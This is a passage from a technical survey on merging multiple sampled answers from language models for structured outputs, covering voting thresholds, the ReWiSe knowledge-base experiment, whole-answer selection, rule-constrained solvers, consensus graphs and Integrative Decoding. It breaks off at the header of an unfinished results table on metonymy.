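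If more than half of the samples are close to the true value, the median is too, regardless of the other values. The median also requires no tolerance, so it avoids the problems of grouping near-equal measurements. It can fail when the errors all lie on one side. For example, if the true value is 50 and the samples are 50, 50, 60, 70 and 80, the vote returns 50 but the median is 60.

The median can also be a number that no sample gave. If two samples put a stadium's capacity at 30,000 and two put it at 60,000, the median is 45,000, although both original figures may be real. AKBC (2026), a workshop that runs a competition on such facts, notes that a stadium may have different capacities before and after a renovation, or for seats and in total, and asks for the highest published figure. Specifying which capacity is wanted helps more here than changing how the answers are averaged.

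### Lists and thresholds

For a list, the program can count each item separately and keep those that reach a threshold. If *A*ᵢ is the list in sample *i* of *n*, and θ is the threshold, an item *e* stays in the output when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(e\in A_i)\ \ge\ \theta$$

Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq (2025), in *ReWiSe*, illustrate this element-wise voting with the land neighbours of the United States. Four samples give [Canada, Mexico], [Mexico], [Canada] and [Canada, Panama]. A vote on whole lists is a four-way tie, because no two lists are the same. Counting countries at a threshold of 0.5 gives the correct answer:

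| Country | Samples | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | keep |
| Mexico | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | keep |
| Panama | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | drop |

Mexico is exactly on the threshold, so a program that required more than half of the samples would lose it.

Raising the vote threshold can only remove items from the output, so recall, the share of correct items that the output contains, stays the same or falls. Precision, the share of returned items that are correct, usually rises, as long as wrong items get fewer votes than correct ones.

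An early test of item voting came from materials science. Khalighinejad, Circi and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Polymer Nanocomposite Samples from Full-Length Documents*, had GPT-4 Turbo read whole papers on plastics with added particles and list every material they described, each with its polymer, its filler and the amount of filler. They drew eight samples at a temperature of 0.7 and kept an entry if at least three samples contained it. On 141 test papers they compared the vote with a single answer at temperature zero. The strict score counts an entry as correct only if all three parts are right, and the partial score gives credit for each part:

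| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, strict | 44.8 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| Vote, strict | 51.6 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| One answer, partial | 64.9 | 43.8 | 52.3 |
| Vote, partial | 73.5 | 43.8 | 54.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in precision. The vote removed poorly supported entries, but it could not add materials that the model never listed, such as those whose composition appears only in a graph. When the researchers instead cut each paper down to its most relevant passages, a single answer did almost as well with less computation, reaching a partial F1 of 54.8 and a strict F1 of 36.9.

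Khalighinejad and colleagues chose three out of eight by trying different settings on 52 other papers. Their results show why a threshold should be a share of the samples and not a fixed number. Requiring support from three samples gave an F1 of 43.4 with eight samples (38%) but only 36.0 with five (60%). With five samples, requiring two gave 41.4. The best results came from thresholds between about 30% and 40%, well below a majority, though with so few papers a difference of a point or two may be chance.

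### Samples that a program cannot read

The support for a list item depends on whether unreadable samples count in the total, as it does for a single answer. Suppose a model is asked ten times to list the medicines in a doctor's note, and four outputs break off before the list is complete. Of the six readable lists, all contain aspirin, four contain metformin and three contain warfarin. If all ten samples count, only aspirin, with support of 0.6, reaches a threshold of 0.5. If only the readable lists count, metformin's support rises from 0.4 to 0.67 and warfarin's from 0.3 to exactly 0.5.

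| Medicine | Share of the 6 readable samples | Share of all 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 1.00, keep | 0.60, keep |
| Metformin | 0.67, keep | 0.40, drop |
| Warfarin | 0.50, keep | 0.30, drop |

Dividing by six returns three medicines, and dividing by ten returns one. The better denominator depends on why the four samples failed. If the failures are unrelated to the content, the readable samples are a fair selection and six is better. But an output limit cuts off long lists more often than short ones, so the readable samples may be the ones that left medicines out. In that case, raising the limit and drawing the four samples again is better than adjusting the count.

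For single answers, Perez and Fusco's tool leaves unreadable runs out of the vote but includes them when it calculates agreement. If one run answers "yes" and two are unreadable, the tool returns "yes" but reports that it found no consensus.

An empty list, unlike an unreadable one, is a valid answer that counts against every item, so it belongs in the denominator. The program should not count the word "None" as an item. Otherwise, if eight of 20 samples give "None" for a company's stock-exchange listing and seven give the New York exchange, a threshold of 0.3 would return both.

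### The ReWiSe experiment

Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq combined these rules in their entry to a competition that Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues (2025) describe in *LM-KBC 2025*. Every team had to fill in missing facts in a knowledge base, using only Qwen3-8B, without a search engine or further training. The 477 test questions covered six kinds of fact: a country's land neighbours, the stock exchanges that list a company, the city where a person died, a place's area, a venue's capacity and an award's winners.

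The method had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 20 examples of reasoning by hand. For land borders, for instance, the reasoning goes round the compass and names the neighbour on each side.
2. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, imitated these examples on the training questions. The researchers kept 2,878 of its 4,590 outputs, those whose final answer was correct or correct but incomplete.
3. Qwen3-8B answered each new question 20 times. Each prompt contained five examples of the same kind of question, drawn at random from the 2,878.
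4. A program discarded the reasoning and merged the answers with a rule for that kind of question, chosen on validation data.

The voting rules varied widely by type of answer. The program kept a neighbouring country if half of the samples named it, a stock exchange if 30% did, and an award winner if one in 20 did. For a city of death, it chose the most common answer, which could be "None". For areas and capacities, it took the median.

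The score, macro-F1, is the average F1 over the questions. On the test set the method reached 0.444, against 0.212 for the organisers' baseline, and won the competition. The baseline used a single sample, no written reasoning and different examples, so this gain does not measure the effect of voting alone. In a closer comparison on the validation data, the model reasoned in both cases and only the number of samples and the merging differed. The score rose from 0.197 with one sample to 0.415 with 20.

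The researchers drew up to 100 samples, but scores generally levelled off at around 20, and at around ten for stock exchanges. Random sampling produced most of the useful variation by itself, though varying the examples in the prompt helped a little. The score averaged 0.398 over seven runs when all 20 prompts contained the same five examples, compared with 0.415 when examples were drawn afresh each time.

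The jump from 0.197 to 0.415 almost certainly exaggerates what voting did, however. In the later thesis, Albert-Roulhac repeated the comparison with the same model and method, and the voted score hardly changed, at 0.417. But a single sample now scored 0.367, so the gain shrank from 0.218 to 0.050:

| Kind of question | Merging rule in the rerun | One sample | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land neighbours | threshold 0.5 | 0.858 | 0.911 |
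| Stock exchanges | threshold 0.35 | 0.463 | 0.597 |
| City of death | plurality, with "None" | 0.387 | 0.430 |
| Area | median | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Venue capacity | plurality | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| Award winners | threshold 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.073 |
| All questions | | 0.367 | 0.417 |

Even the gain of 0.050 may be a slight overestimate, because the merging rules were tuned on the same questions used for scoring. Voting helped most with stock exchanges and did not help with areas, where the model either recalled the figure or did not.

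### What a vote for "none" is worth

The thesis does not explain why the single-sample score rose so much, but the scores for cities of death suggest a reason. On this task, one sample per question had a precision of 0.075 in the original validation results and 0.605 in the rerun. Under the competition's rules, precision is 1 if a system returns nothing, recall is 1 if there is nothing to find, and F1 is 0 if only the system's list or only the correct list is empty. With a precision of 0.075, almost none of the original single-sample answers can have counted as empty. Yet the prompt offered "None" as an answer and the model often gave it, as the Martinescu votes show. The scoring probably treated "None" as the name of a city in the original single-sample results but as an empty answer after voting.

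The baseline's test results have the same pattern. Since a person has at most one city of death, the published averages for the 100 test questions are enough to work out approximate counts:

| Outcome | Baseline | 20-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct city | 8 | 7 |
| Correctly empty | 0 | 49 |
| Empty, though the database has a city | 0 | 29 |
| Scored as a wrong city | 92 | 15 |

The score on this task rose from 0.08 to 0.56, which accounts for more than two fifths of the method's total test gain over the baseline. All of that rise came from empty answers, since the vote found one fewer correct city than the baseline. About 57 of the 100 people had no city of death in the database, so a program that always answered "None" would have scored about 0.57, higher than any competing system.

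The rerun, where a single sample also gets credit for empty answers, is a fairer test of voting. Recall fell from 0.540 to 0.520 while F1 rose from 0.387 to 0.430, which amounts to about two fewer correct cities and six more correct empty answers per hundred people. Voting made the output more accurate by withholding doubtful cities rather than finding more correct ones.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what an empty field means to the database's users. Under AKBC's rules for the 2026 competition, the answer is left empty if the person is alive or if no city is known. A model may also write "None" because it does not know the person. One of the handwritten examples encourages this by answering "None" on the grounds that no information suggests the man has died. This guess earns credit whenever the field happens to be empty. For the 29 people whose city the database does contain,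 a reader could take the empty field to mean that they are still alive. If the prompt offered "there is none" and "I do not know" as separate answers, the program could count the first as a vote and treat the second as a reason to abstain.

The way an empty answer is written can affect a score. In the forum thread *Test subject entities released*, a team in an earlier edition of the competition reported that the scoring program accepted "none" and "null" as empty answers but crashed on an actual null value. A comparison of voted and unvoted outputs therefore needs both to represent empty answers in the same way.

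### Award winners and the limits of a threshold

Some awards have more than 200 winners, and Qwen3-8B could not list them all in one answer. So Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq wrote examples that named only a subgroup, such as the 1990 winners of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize. They expected different samples to cover different subgroups, making the merged list longer than any single one.

Self-consistency usually assumes that correct items recur across samples while wrong ones vary, but here the correct items vary too. On the validation data, the best threshold was 0.05. With 20 samples, that keeps every name that appears even once, so the merge removes only duplicates. On the test set, precision was 0.054, so on average about one name in 19 was correct, and recall was 0.193. The baseline's single answer had a precision of 0.240 and a recall of 0.090, and its F1 was higher, at 0.117 against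 0.083. The merge's lower F1 barely affected the overall score because only ten of the 477 questions concerned awards.

A higher threshold would have removed many of the wrong names, but also many of the right ones. Suppose an award has 30 little-known winners, each of whom the model names in 10% of its samples, and there are 200 wrong names that it produces in 5% of its samples each. For 20 independent samples, the expected results are:

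| Samples required | Real winners kept (of 30) | Wrong names kept (of 200) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 26.4 | 128.3 | 17% |
| 3 of 20 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 39% |
| 5 of 20 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 72% |

No row is satisfactory. A threshold sorts names only by how often they occur, so it cannot separate a real winner whom the model seldom names from an invented name that occurs about as often. Several hundred samples would help in this example, because the two rates differ and a larger count would show the difference. If the rates are the same, or a wrong name is more frequent, no number of samples is enough.

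Wrong names can recur across samples for understandable reasons. Albert-Roulhac asked the model 20 times who had won the Sakharov Prize, the European Parliament's human-rights award, and kept every name that appeared at least twice. The list included Andrei Sakharov, the prize's namesake, who never won it.

Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. When Albert-Roulhac asked who had won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, all five answers included Gerty Cori, who did win it. When the question was about the women who had won it, none of the five answers included her, so a vote threshold would keep her in the first case and drop her in the second.

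Albert-Roulhac had more success by dividing the task before voting. The model first wrote ten narrower questions about each award, for example about one decade or one group of winners. It then answered each question 20 times, and the program applied a threshold to each set of answers before joining the ten lists. On the validation data, recall rose from 0.055 to 0.118 and F1 from 0.073 to 0.110, while precision fell from 0.182 to 0.141. This took 200 samples per award instead of 20, but drawing more than 20 samples for the original question had brought little improvement. Another team in the competition, He and Razniewski, also split up the award question but filtered the candidates with additional rules. Kalo and colleagues report that this system had the best test result on awards, with a precision of 0.164, a recall of 0.205 and an F1 of 0.176.

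## Merging answers whose parts must fit together

Counting items separately works for a list of neighbouring countries, since Canada can be right whatever happens to Mexico. The fields of a prescription depend on one another. Suppose three samples extract a blood thinner from the same doctor's note (an invented case):

| | Drug | Dose | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | warfarin | 5 mg | once daily |
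| Sample 2 | warfarin | 2.5 mg | twice daily |
| Sample 3 | apixaban | 5 mg | twice daily |
| Vote on each field | warfarin | 5 mg | twice daily |

Element-wise voting returns warfarin 5 mg twice daily. Two of the three samples support each value, but no sample proposed that combination. The record gives 10 mg of warfarin a day, twice the daily dose in both samples that named warfarin, and too much warfarin can cause severe bleeding. The error comes from the apixaban sample, which was outvoted on the drug but cast the deciding vote on both the dose and the frequency. A threshold of 0.6 doesn't catch the error, because the agreement on every field is 0.67.

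### How majorities come to contradict each other

The contradiction shows up if the program also calculates the total daily dose in each sample. Two samples give 5 mg and one gives 10 mg, so the majority total is 5 mg. But the majority dose and frequency are 5 mg twice a day, which makes 10 mg, so the majorities contradict each other even though each sample is consistent.

Philosophers and political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. In the usual example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it. The first judge accepts both points and finds the defendant liable. The second accepts only that there was a contract, and the third accepts only that the defendant did what the contract would have forbidden, so both reject liability. Most of the judges therefore reject liability, even though it follows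 from two points that each have majority support.

Suppose a set of questions includes two independent statements and their conjunction. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers to these questions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions from each voter, treats all voters alike, and settles each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone. A merging rule for linked fields therefore has to let the votes on one field affect another, or sometimes return no answer.

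Element-wise voting often breaks the rules that an output must obey. A valid flowchart, for instance, has a single starting point, and every decision in it leads to at least two places. Chen and colleagues sampled ten flowcharts for each description and kept the arrows that most samples contained. With GPT-4o, 96.6% of single answers obeyed all the rules, but only 71.5% of the voted flowcharts did. The researchers tested four models on flowcharts and on taxonomies, which arrange concepts in a tree. Voting made rule-breaking more common in seven of these eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the other.

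A merged output can also satisfy the rules and still be wrong. In another of their tests, models turned questions about a picture into small programs that compute the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, voting on the parts raised the share of programs that ran, from 48% to 86%, but the share that gave the right answer fell from 38% to 19%.

Element-wise voting is still worth using where the fields are independent. Take a record with thirty such fields, each correct in 90% of samples. With five samples, a majority vote on each field gets the whole record right about 77% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five samples is entirely correct is only 19%, so a method that returns a single sample can get the whole record right at most 19% of the time.

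A simple precaution is to group the fields that depend on each other and count each group as one item. The study that extracted polymer composites from papers treated polymer, filler and amount as one entry. Grouping the prescription's fields this way gives three different groups with one vote each, so the case goes to a person. That is the right result here, but two samples match exactly less often as a group gains fields, so large groups also send many harmless cases to a person.

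### Returning one sample unchanged

Whole-answer selection avoids new combinations by returning one of the samples as it stands. The usual rule is to compare each sample with all the others and return the one that is most similar to them on average. With *m* samples and a similarity measure *s*,

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(y_i,y_j)$$

This is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, which researchers in speech recognition and translation used long before large language models. The "risk" of an answer is its expected loss, estimated by comparing the answer with the other samples because the correct answer is unknown. If *s* is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the rule becomes the plurality vote. A graded *s* gives partial credit for similarity, so the rule can still choose an answer when no two samples are the same.

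The result depends heavily on how the program measures similarity. If similarity is the share of matching fields, every pair of the three prescriptions matches in one field out of three, so apixaban ties with both warfarin samples. If the program adds the total daily dose as a fourth field, the two warfarin samples match in two fields out of four and every other pair in one. Each warfarin sample then has an average similarity of 0.375 to the other two samples, against 0.25 for apixaban. Warfarin 5 mg once daily and 2.5 mg twice daily still tie, but both give 5 mg a day, and each is a record that a sample proposed.

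Self-certainty, a measure from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, could break such a tie. It is higher the further the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the whole output. It is a poor substitute for voting. With eight samples from Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, choosing the most certain sample was right 54.6% of the time, while a plain vote was right 58.6% of the time. But giving more weight to the votes of more certain samples raised accuracy with 64 samples from 63.4% to 64.1%.

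Selection also cannot remove inventions when every sample contains one. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, asked models for scientific references to support false claims, where the right response is to refuse. Qwen2.5-72B supplied references in 76% of cases on average, and in 75% after minimum Bayes risk selection. The samples may each have named different papers, but the method had to return one of the samples.

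### Letting a model choose

A similarity measure needs somebody to define it. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, left the comparison to the model instead:

1. They drew several answers to the same question, eight in most experiments.
2. They put the question and all the numbered answers into one prompt, which ended with the instruction "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus."
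3. The model replied with a number, and the method returned that answer.

Since the model supplies only the number of the answer it chooses, it cannot alter that answer. It could do so if the prompt had it write the answer out again.

The results were close to those of counting. The last column below gives the score of someone who always picked the best of the eight samples:

| Task and model | Greedy | Vote by counting | Model's choice | Best of eight |
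|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems, PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| Competition mathematics, PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| Database queries, GPT-3.5 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |

The database queries are the most relevant example here, because a query is a structured output and two different queries can do the same thing. The model only read the queries, yet it did as well as the counting method, which ran each one and compared the results. In another example, the answer was a list of names, and no two samples gave the same list. The model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the other lists, roughly as a good similarity measure would.

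The gap to the last column is large, especially in competition mathematics. Often a correct answer was among the eight but was not the one that most resembled the others, so a better judge of consistency would not close the gap.

The Google researchers tested the effect of order by shuffling the answers five times. Accuracy on the word problems was 89.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and they concluded that order has a minimal effect. But average accuracy is a weak test of this, because a model that always chose the first answer would be choosing a random sample after each shuffle, and its average would also be stable. PaLM 2-L was clearly doing more than that, since a random sample was right only 82.9% of the time, but smaller models may not be. In *Integrative Decoding*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried the method on models with seven to nine billion parameters and found that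 it tended to pick the first answer in the prompt. A more direct test is to shuffle the samples and count how often the model chooses a different one.

Prompt length causes more trouble. In the original experiments, accuracy on the word problems fell when the number of samples rose from eight to sixteen, and the model's choice matched the vote count less often. Chen and colleagues at Google attribute this to weak understanding of long prompts and to imperfect counting, and recommend about eight samples. Kang and colleagues saw the same decline with Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on the word problems fell from 87.3% with eight samples to 85.7% with 64, while that of a plain vote rose from 89.4% to 91.0%. They left out the many-sample result for some of the harder problem sets because over a fifth of the prompts no longer fitted in the model's context window. On coding tasks, the 8B model's choices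 were worse than its greedy output, although a model with 32 billion parameters did benefit.

The instruction can be changed to suit the task. For summaries, asking for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one improved word overlap with human summaries by about two points. In extraction, the same wording would probably do harm, because the most detailed sample may well be the one with invented entries.

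Finally, the method gives no agreement score, so a program cannot apply a threshold. The simplest fix is to compare the chosen answer with the other samples, using an ordinary matching rule, and to abstain if too few support it.

### Comparing learned summaries

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* replaces the long prompt with a calculation. The program appends six special tokens to each sampled answer, runs the model on them, and averages the model's internal vectors for these tokens to get a summary of the answer. The researchers trained only the six tokens. Training moved the summaries of answers with the same conclusion closer together and those of answers with different conclusions further apart.

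The program then computes the cosine similarity *S*ᵢⱼ between every pair of summaries and returns the answer with the highest score

$$w_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(S_{ij}/0.5)$$

where *N* is the number of samples. The exponential favours answers with a few very close neighbours over answers that are moderately close to everything. Suppose one answer has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two others, and another has 0.5 and 0.5. Their plain averages are equal, but under this formula the first scores 3.6 and the second 2.7. This reduces the risk of returning a sample that lies halfway between two camps and belongs to neither.

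With ten samples from Llama 3.1 8B, the method chose an answer from the largest group of agreeing samples 93% of the time, averaged over seven tests. Universal Self-Consistency did so 79% of the time, only slightly more often than a random pick (75%). With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Universal Self-Consistency reached 90%, which again suggests that asking a model to choose is mainly useful with large models.

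The new method improved accuracy only modestly. For the small Llama model, it averaged 72.3% over six short-answer tests, compared with 72.2% for counting identical answers and 67.7% for Universal Self-Consistency. On longer answers, its average score was 65.2, against 64.8 for Universal Self-Consistency. It added at most 0.9% to the running time of the three models tested, while the long prompt added between 7% and 18%. But it requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with models that companies offer only through an interface. The tests did not cover records or database links, where one wrong digit may barely change a summary vector.

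### Voting under rules

Sometimes a program can check whether the parts of an output fit together, because the rules are explicit. It can then keep the votes on individual parts but consider only combinations that obey the rules. Chen and colleagues did this for their diagrams with a method they call AbsCon:

1. They discarded samples that a program could not parse as a diagram.
2. They matched the boxes and arrows of the remaining samples, using text embeddings for the labels and the layout of the whole diagram to settle doubtful cases.
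3. They calculated the agreement *P*(*a*) for each element *a*.
4. A solver, a standard program for optimisation problems, searched for the best set of elements that obeyed all the rules.

With *x*ₐ equal to 1 if element *a* is in the output and 0 if it is not, the solver maximises

$$\sum_a \Big[x_a\log P(a)+(1-x_a)\log\big(1-P(a)\big)\Big]$$

Including an element changes the total by log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which is positive when more than half of the samples contain it. Without rules, the result is therefore a majority vote on each element. The rules change the result when the elements chosen by majority do not fit together.

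Suppose ten samples arrange a list of words in a tree, and four place "spaniel" under "dog", three under "hunting dog" and three under "mammal". No parent has a majority, so a plain vote leaves "spaniel" unattached. The rules allow only one word without a parent, so the solver has to put it somewhere. The penalty is 0.41 for "dog" and 0.85 for each of the others, so the solver puts "spaniel" under "dog".

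That explains why the rules mostly improved recall. These are the scores for the taxonomies, where "one answer" comes from a single run at a temperature close to zero:

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Obeys all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one answer | 72.5 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, vote on each link | 83.1 | 43.4 | 54.3 | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, vote under rules | 82.9 | 69.2 | 73.8 | 100% |
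| GPT-4o, one answer | 75.8 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 83% |
| GPT-4o, vote on each link | 84.1 | 54.5 | 64.0 | 75% |
| GPT-4o, vote under rules | 80.0 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 99% |

Enforcing rules helps less when breaking them is not the main source of error. On flowcharts, nearly all the outputs became valid, but F1 rose by only 0.78 points on average. On the questions about pictures, accuracy rose by about 27 points on average, but discarding every program that failed to run and voting on the answers of the rest achieved most of this gain. AbsCon beat this much simpler method by only 1.0 to 4.3 points, depending on the model, so discarding samples that break the rules is worth trying before building a solver.

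The solver can never remove an element that appears in every sample, even a wrong one, because the formula's term for leaving it out is log 0, which is minus infinity. A program could avoid this by capping *P* slightly below 1, but frequent mistakes would still remain in the output as long as they broke no rule. With Llama 3.1 8B, performance declined slightly on two of the three tasks as the number of samples grew. The researchers suspect that the small model was repeating the same mistakes.

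### Scoring labels by their votes

Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, applied the same idea to labels. In one of their tasks, a model read tweets by members of the US Congress and decided which of five moral themes each tweet expressed and what role each person or thing in it played. A role had to belong to the tweet's theme, and no two people or things could have the same role. The researchers asked the model about each label separately, several times each, and scored each label by its share of the answers. A solver then found the permitted combination with the highest total score.

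One tweet was about a congressman who met veterans to discuss a health programme. Before the search, its labels came from three different themes: the tweet was about authority, the programme provided care, and the veterans were being loyal. The solver changed the tweet's theme to care and relabelled the veterans as recipients of care.

The gains were larger for Llama 3.1 8B, whose F1 rose from 0.419 to 0.447 on themes and from 0.276 to 0.317 on roles. GPT-5 broke the rules 817 times without the solver and never with it, but its F1 rose only from 0.563 to 0.567 on themes and from 0.456 to 0.473 on roles. A single GPT-5 prompt that stated the rules in words and asked for all the labels at once scored higher still, at 0.577 on themes and 0.535 on roles. Strong models may fit the parts of an answer together better when they produce them all at once than when a solver assembles them from separate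 votes.

Rules can also spread errors. Pauk and Pacheco tested this on coreference, the task of deciding which phrases in a text refer to the same thing. If A and B refer to the same thing, and B and C do too, then so must A and C. Suppose the agreement is 0.9 for linking A and B, 0.9 for B and C, and 0.2 for A and C. Accepting all three links scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0, while accepting only the first scores 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The solver adds the link between A and C, which eight out of ten answers rejected, so if one of the strong links was wrong, the result now has two errors.

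The rule still helped overall with vote shares as scores, raising F1 from 0.747 to 0.781 on biomedical texts. With poorer scores, such as the model's stated confidence, it lowered F1 from 0.599 to 0.577. The search took about three seconds for a document with 154 pairs of phrases, compared with two minutes for the sampling.

AbsCon selects only elements that occur in at least one sample, although it may combine them in a new way. Pauk and Pacheco's solver, by contrast, considers every permitted label, including those with no votes. If all the answers give two entities in a tweet the same role, the ban on duplicates can force the solver to give one of them a role that no answer proposed.

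Rules help with the prescription only if they include some medical knowledge. Suppose the program scores a record by adding up the votes for its drug, dose, frequency and daily total, and the only rule is that dose times frequency must equal the total. Warfarin 5 mg once daily then scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7, but 2.5 mg twice daily and the dangerous 5 mg twice daily also score 7. Adding a rule that patients take warfarin once a day would make 5 mg once daily the winner.

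However, such a rule can hide a doctor's mistake from the pharmacist who might have caught it. If the doctor wrote "twice daily" by mistake, the solver would turn the note into a sensible prescription. Rules about the form of a record, such as one parent for each word in a tree, are safe to enforce. When a record breaks a rule about good practice, the program should flag it and leave the text of the note unchanged.

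### Writing a new answer

Long answers often have good material scattered over several samples, and no list of rules to guide the merge. Some methods therefore write a new answer. Ghosh and colleagues build what they call a consensus graph from five samples:

1. An algorithm that biologists developed for comparing proteins lines up the samples word by word.
2. Stretches of text that all the samples share become fixed points.
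3. Between the fixed points, a second model decides which of the differing passages mean the same, and the program calculates the share of samples behind each meaning.
4. The program keeps the passages that reach a threshold and joins them in order.
5. The second model corrects the grammar, or declines to answer if too little is left.

Merging works well against inventions that vary between samples. When asked for references to support false claims, Qwen2.5-72B answered 76% of the time by itself but only 11% of the time after the merge at a threshold of 0.5. Each sample had presumably cited different papers, so hardly any appeared in enough samples to be kept. Asking a model to write a consensus of the five samples reduced the rate only to 33%. On short biographies, 72% of the facts were supported after the merge at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 68% for the average sample.

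It is harder to establish whether the second model adds anything of its own. The researchers checked 25 biographies and found one lost claim and no added ones. That is encouraging, but a model that adds claims to one biography in twenty could easily add none in a sample this small.

The counting can produce a fabricated answer, for the same reason as a vote on fields. Suppose each of the three prescriptions is a sentence such as "The drug is warfarin, the dose is 5 mg and the patient takes it once a day." The shared words separate the drug, the dose and the frequency, so the program counts each independently. At a threshold of 0.5, it writes that the patient takes 5 mg of warfarin twice a day. That sentence is grammatical, so the grammar check leaves it unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the method only where the parts of an answer are independent. For mathematics, they instead use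 the graph to find where solutions diverge, and have the model check its reasoning at those points.

Integrative Decoding merges the samples while the model writes. For each sample, the program builds a prompt that contains the question, that sample, and the question again. It runs all the prompts side by side. At every step it adds up the log-probabilities that the prompts give to each possible next token, picks the token with the highest total, and appends it to all of them:

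$$\hat{y}_t=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p\left(y\mid \hat{y}_{<t},\,[x;r_j;x]\right)$$

Here *x* is the question, *r*ⱼ is the *j*-th of *k* samples, and *ŷ*₍<t₎ is the text so far. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a token is unlikely to be chosen if its probability is very low under even one prompt.

Unlike a vote on fields, this method takes the earlier words into account. Suppose the text so far is "warfarin 5 mg", and the three prompts give "once" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, with the rest going to "twice". The products are 0.018 for "once" and 0.072 for "twice", so the output is the double dose again. But the second prompt contains the sample with 2.5 mg twice daily, and the 5 mg already in the text may lead the model to raise the probability of "once" there to 0.7. The products would then be 0.063 and 0.027, and the output would be correct. The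 method can therefore keep the fields consistent, but it does not guarantee this.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on six small models. When the task was to list five achievements of a computer scientist, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 26.6% with greedy decoding to 42.0%, but Llama 2's rose only from 16.2% to 17.3%. The method's accuracy generally kept rising up to sixteen samples, while Universal Self-Consistency's levelled off or declined. GPT-4 did most of the grading, but human raters did a smaller check on 128 questions. In that check, the method got 65.6% right, two questions more than the best alternative (64.1%), which has the model read all the samples and write a corrected answer.

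The merged answer can include details that are absent from the samples. Asked whether someone can be born of a virgin, the model wrote that Muslims believe this of "the prophet Isa (Jesus)", born of Maryam. Neither Arabic name appears in the four samples the paper prints. The addition is correct, and the researchers instructed the model to add details to long descriptive answers. In a database record, adding details in this way would introduce values that no sample supports.

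The same answer shows that writing a new text does not remove an error that most samples share. Three of the four samples wrongly attributed a belief in virgin birth to Judaism as well as Christianity, though only one said that Jews believe this of Jesus. The merged answer also said so, and the evaluation marked it correct.

### Which repair suits which output

The choice depends mainly on how closely the parts depend on each other and on whether a program can check the fit.

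| Output | Suitable merge | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Short record with linked fields, such as a prescription | Return one sample, comparing derived values such as the daily dose as well | Correct values in the other samples |
| Long record with mostly independent fields | Vote on each field, with linked fields in groups | Some coverage, since groups match less often |
| Diagram, taxonomy or set of labels with firm rules | Vote under rules | The ability to report a real case that breaks the rules |
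| Text made of separate claims | Consensus graph | Claims that few samples mention, and any links between claims |
| Long text that should be complete | Integrative Decoding | The ability to trace each statement to a sample |

Taking a whole prescription from one sample may lose a correction, but that matters less than inventing a dose, and a short record has a fair chance of being entirely correct in at least one sample. A form with thirty fields is better suited to voting on fields separately, because any one sample would almost certainly contain errors. Many real records need both approaches. For example, a hospital form may contain a patient's age, an address and five prescriptions, and the program can vote on the age and address separately and treat each prescription as a unit.

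With any of these methods, a program can quickly check the merged record by looking for at least one sample that contains all the linked values together. Warfarin 5 mg twice daily fails this check. A record that fails can still be correct. On the picture questions, AbsCon with five samples from Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than always picking the best sample would have, so some of its new combinations must have been correct. But no sample directly supports a new combination, even when the samples agree strongly on its parts, and for a prescription that is reason enough to pass it to a person.

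## Results in classification and entity recognition

The effects of voting on labels for sentences and names in a text vary widely, even though these labels are among the simplest structured outputs. Across five studies from 2023 to 2026, the effects ranged from a gain of nearly twelve F1 points to a loss of nearly ten, both in the same paper. Two of the other studies found gains of less than one point.

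Part of the difference comes from the baseline. A random sample is often worse than the greedy answer (the one produced at temperature zero), so voting looks more effective when compared with a random sample. When PaLM 2-L solved school word problems, for example, voting gained 7.5 points over a random sample but only 4.7 over the greedy answer, which takes no more compute to produce than a random sample.

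### Literal and figurative nouns

Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *ConMeC*, tested voting on metonymy, in which a word stands for something related to it. If a bus "decides" to skip a stop, for instance, the word stands for the driver. Models had to say whether a given noun was metonymic or literal in each of 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia, of which human annotators had marked about 28% as metonymic. In the main method, the model first put the noun in a category, such as container or location, and then reasoned through instructions for that category. The researchers sampled at temperatures of 0.4 for the first step and 0.6 for the second, and took a majority vote over up to nine runs. These are the F1 scores for metonymic uses:

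| Runs | Llama 3.1 70B, direct answer | Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
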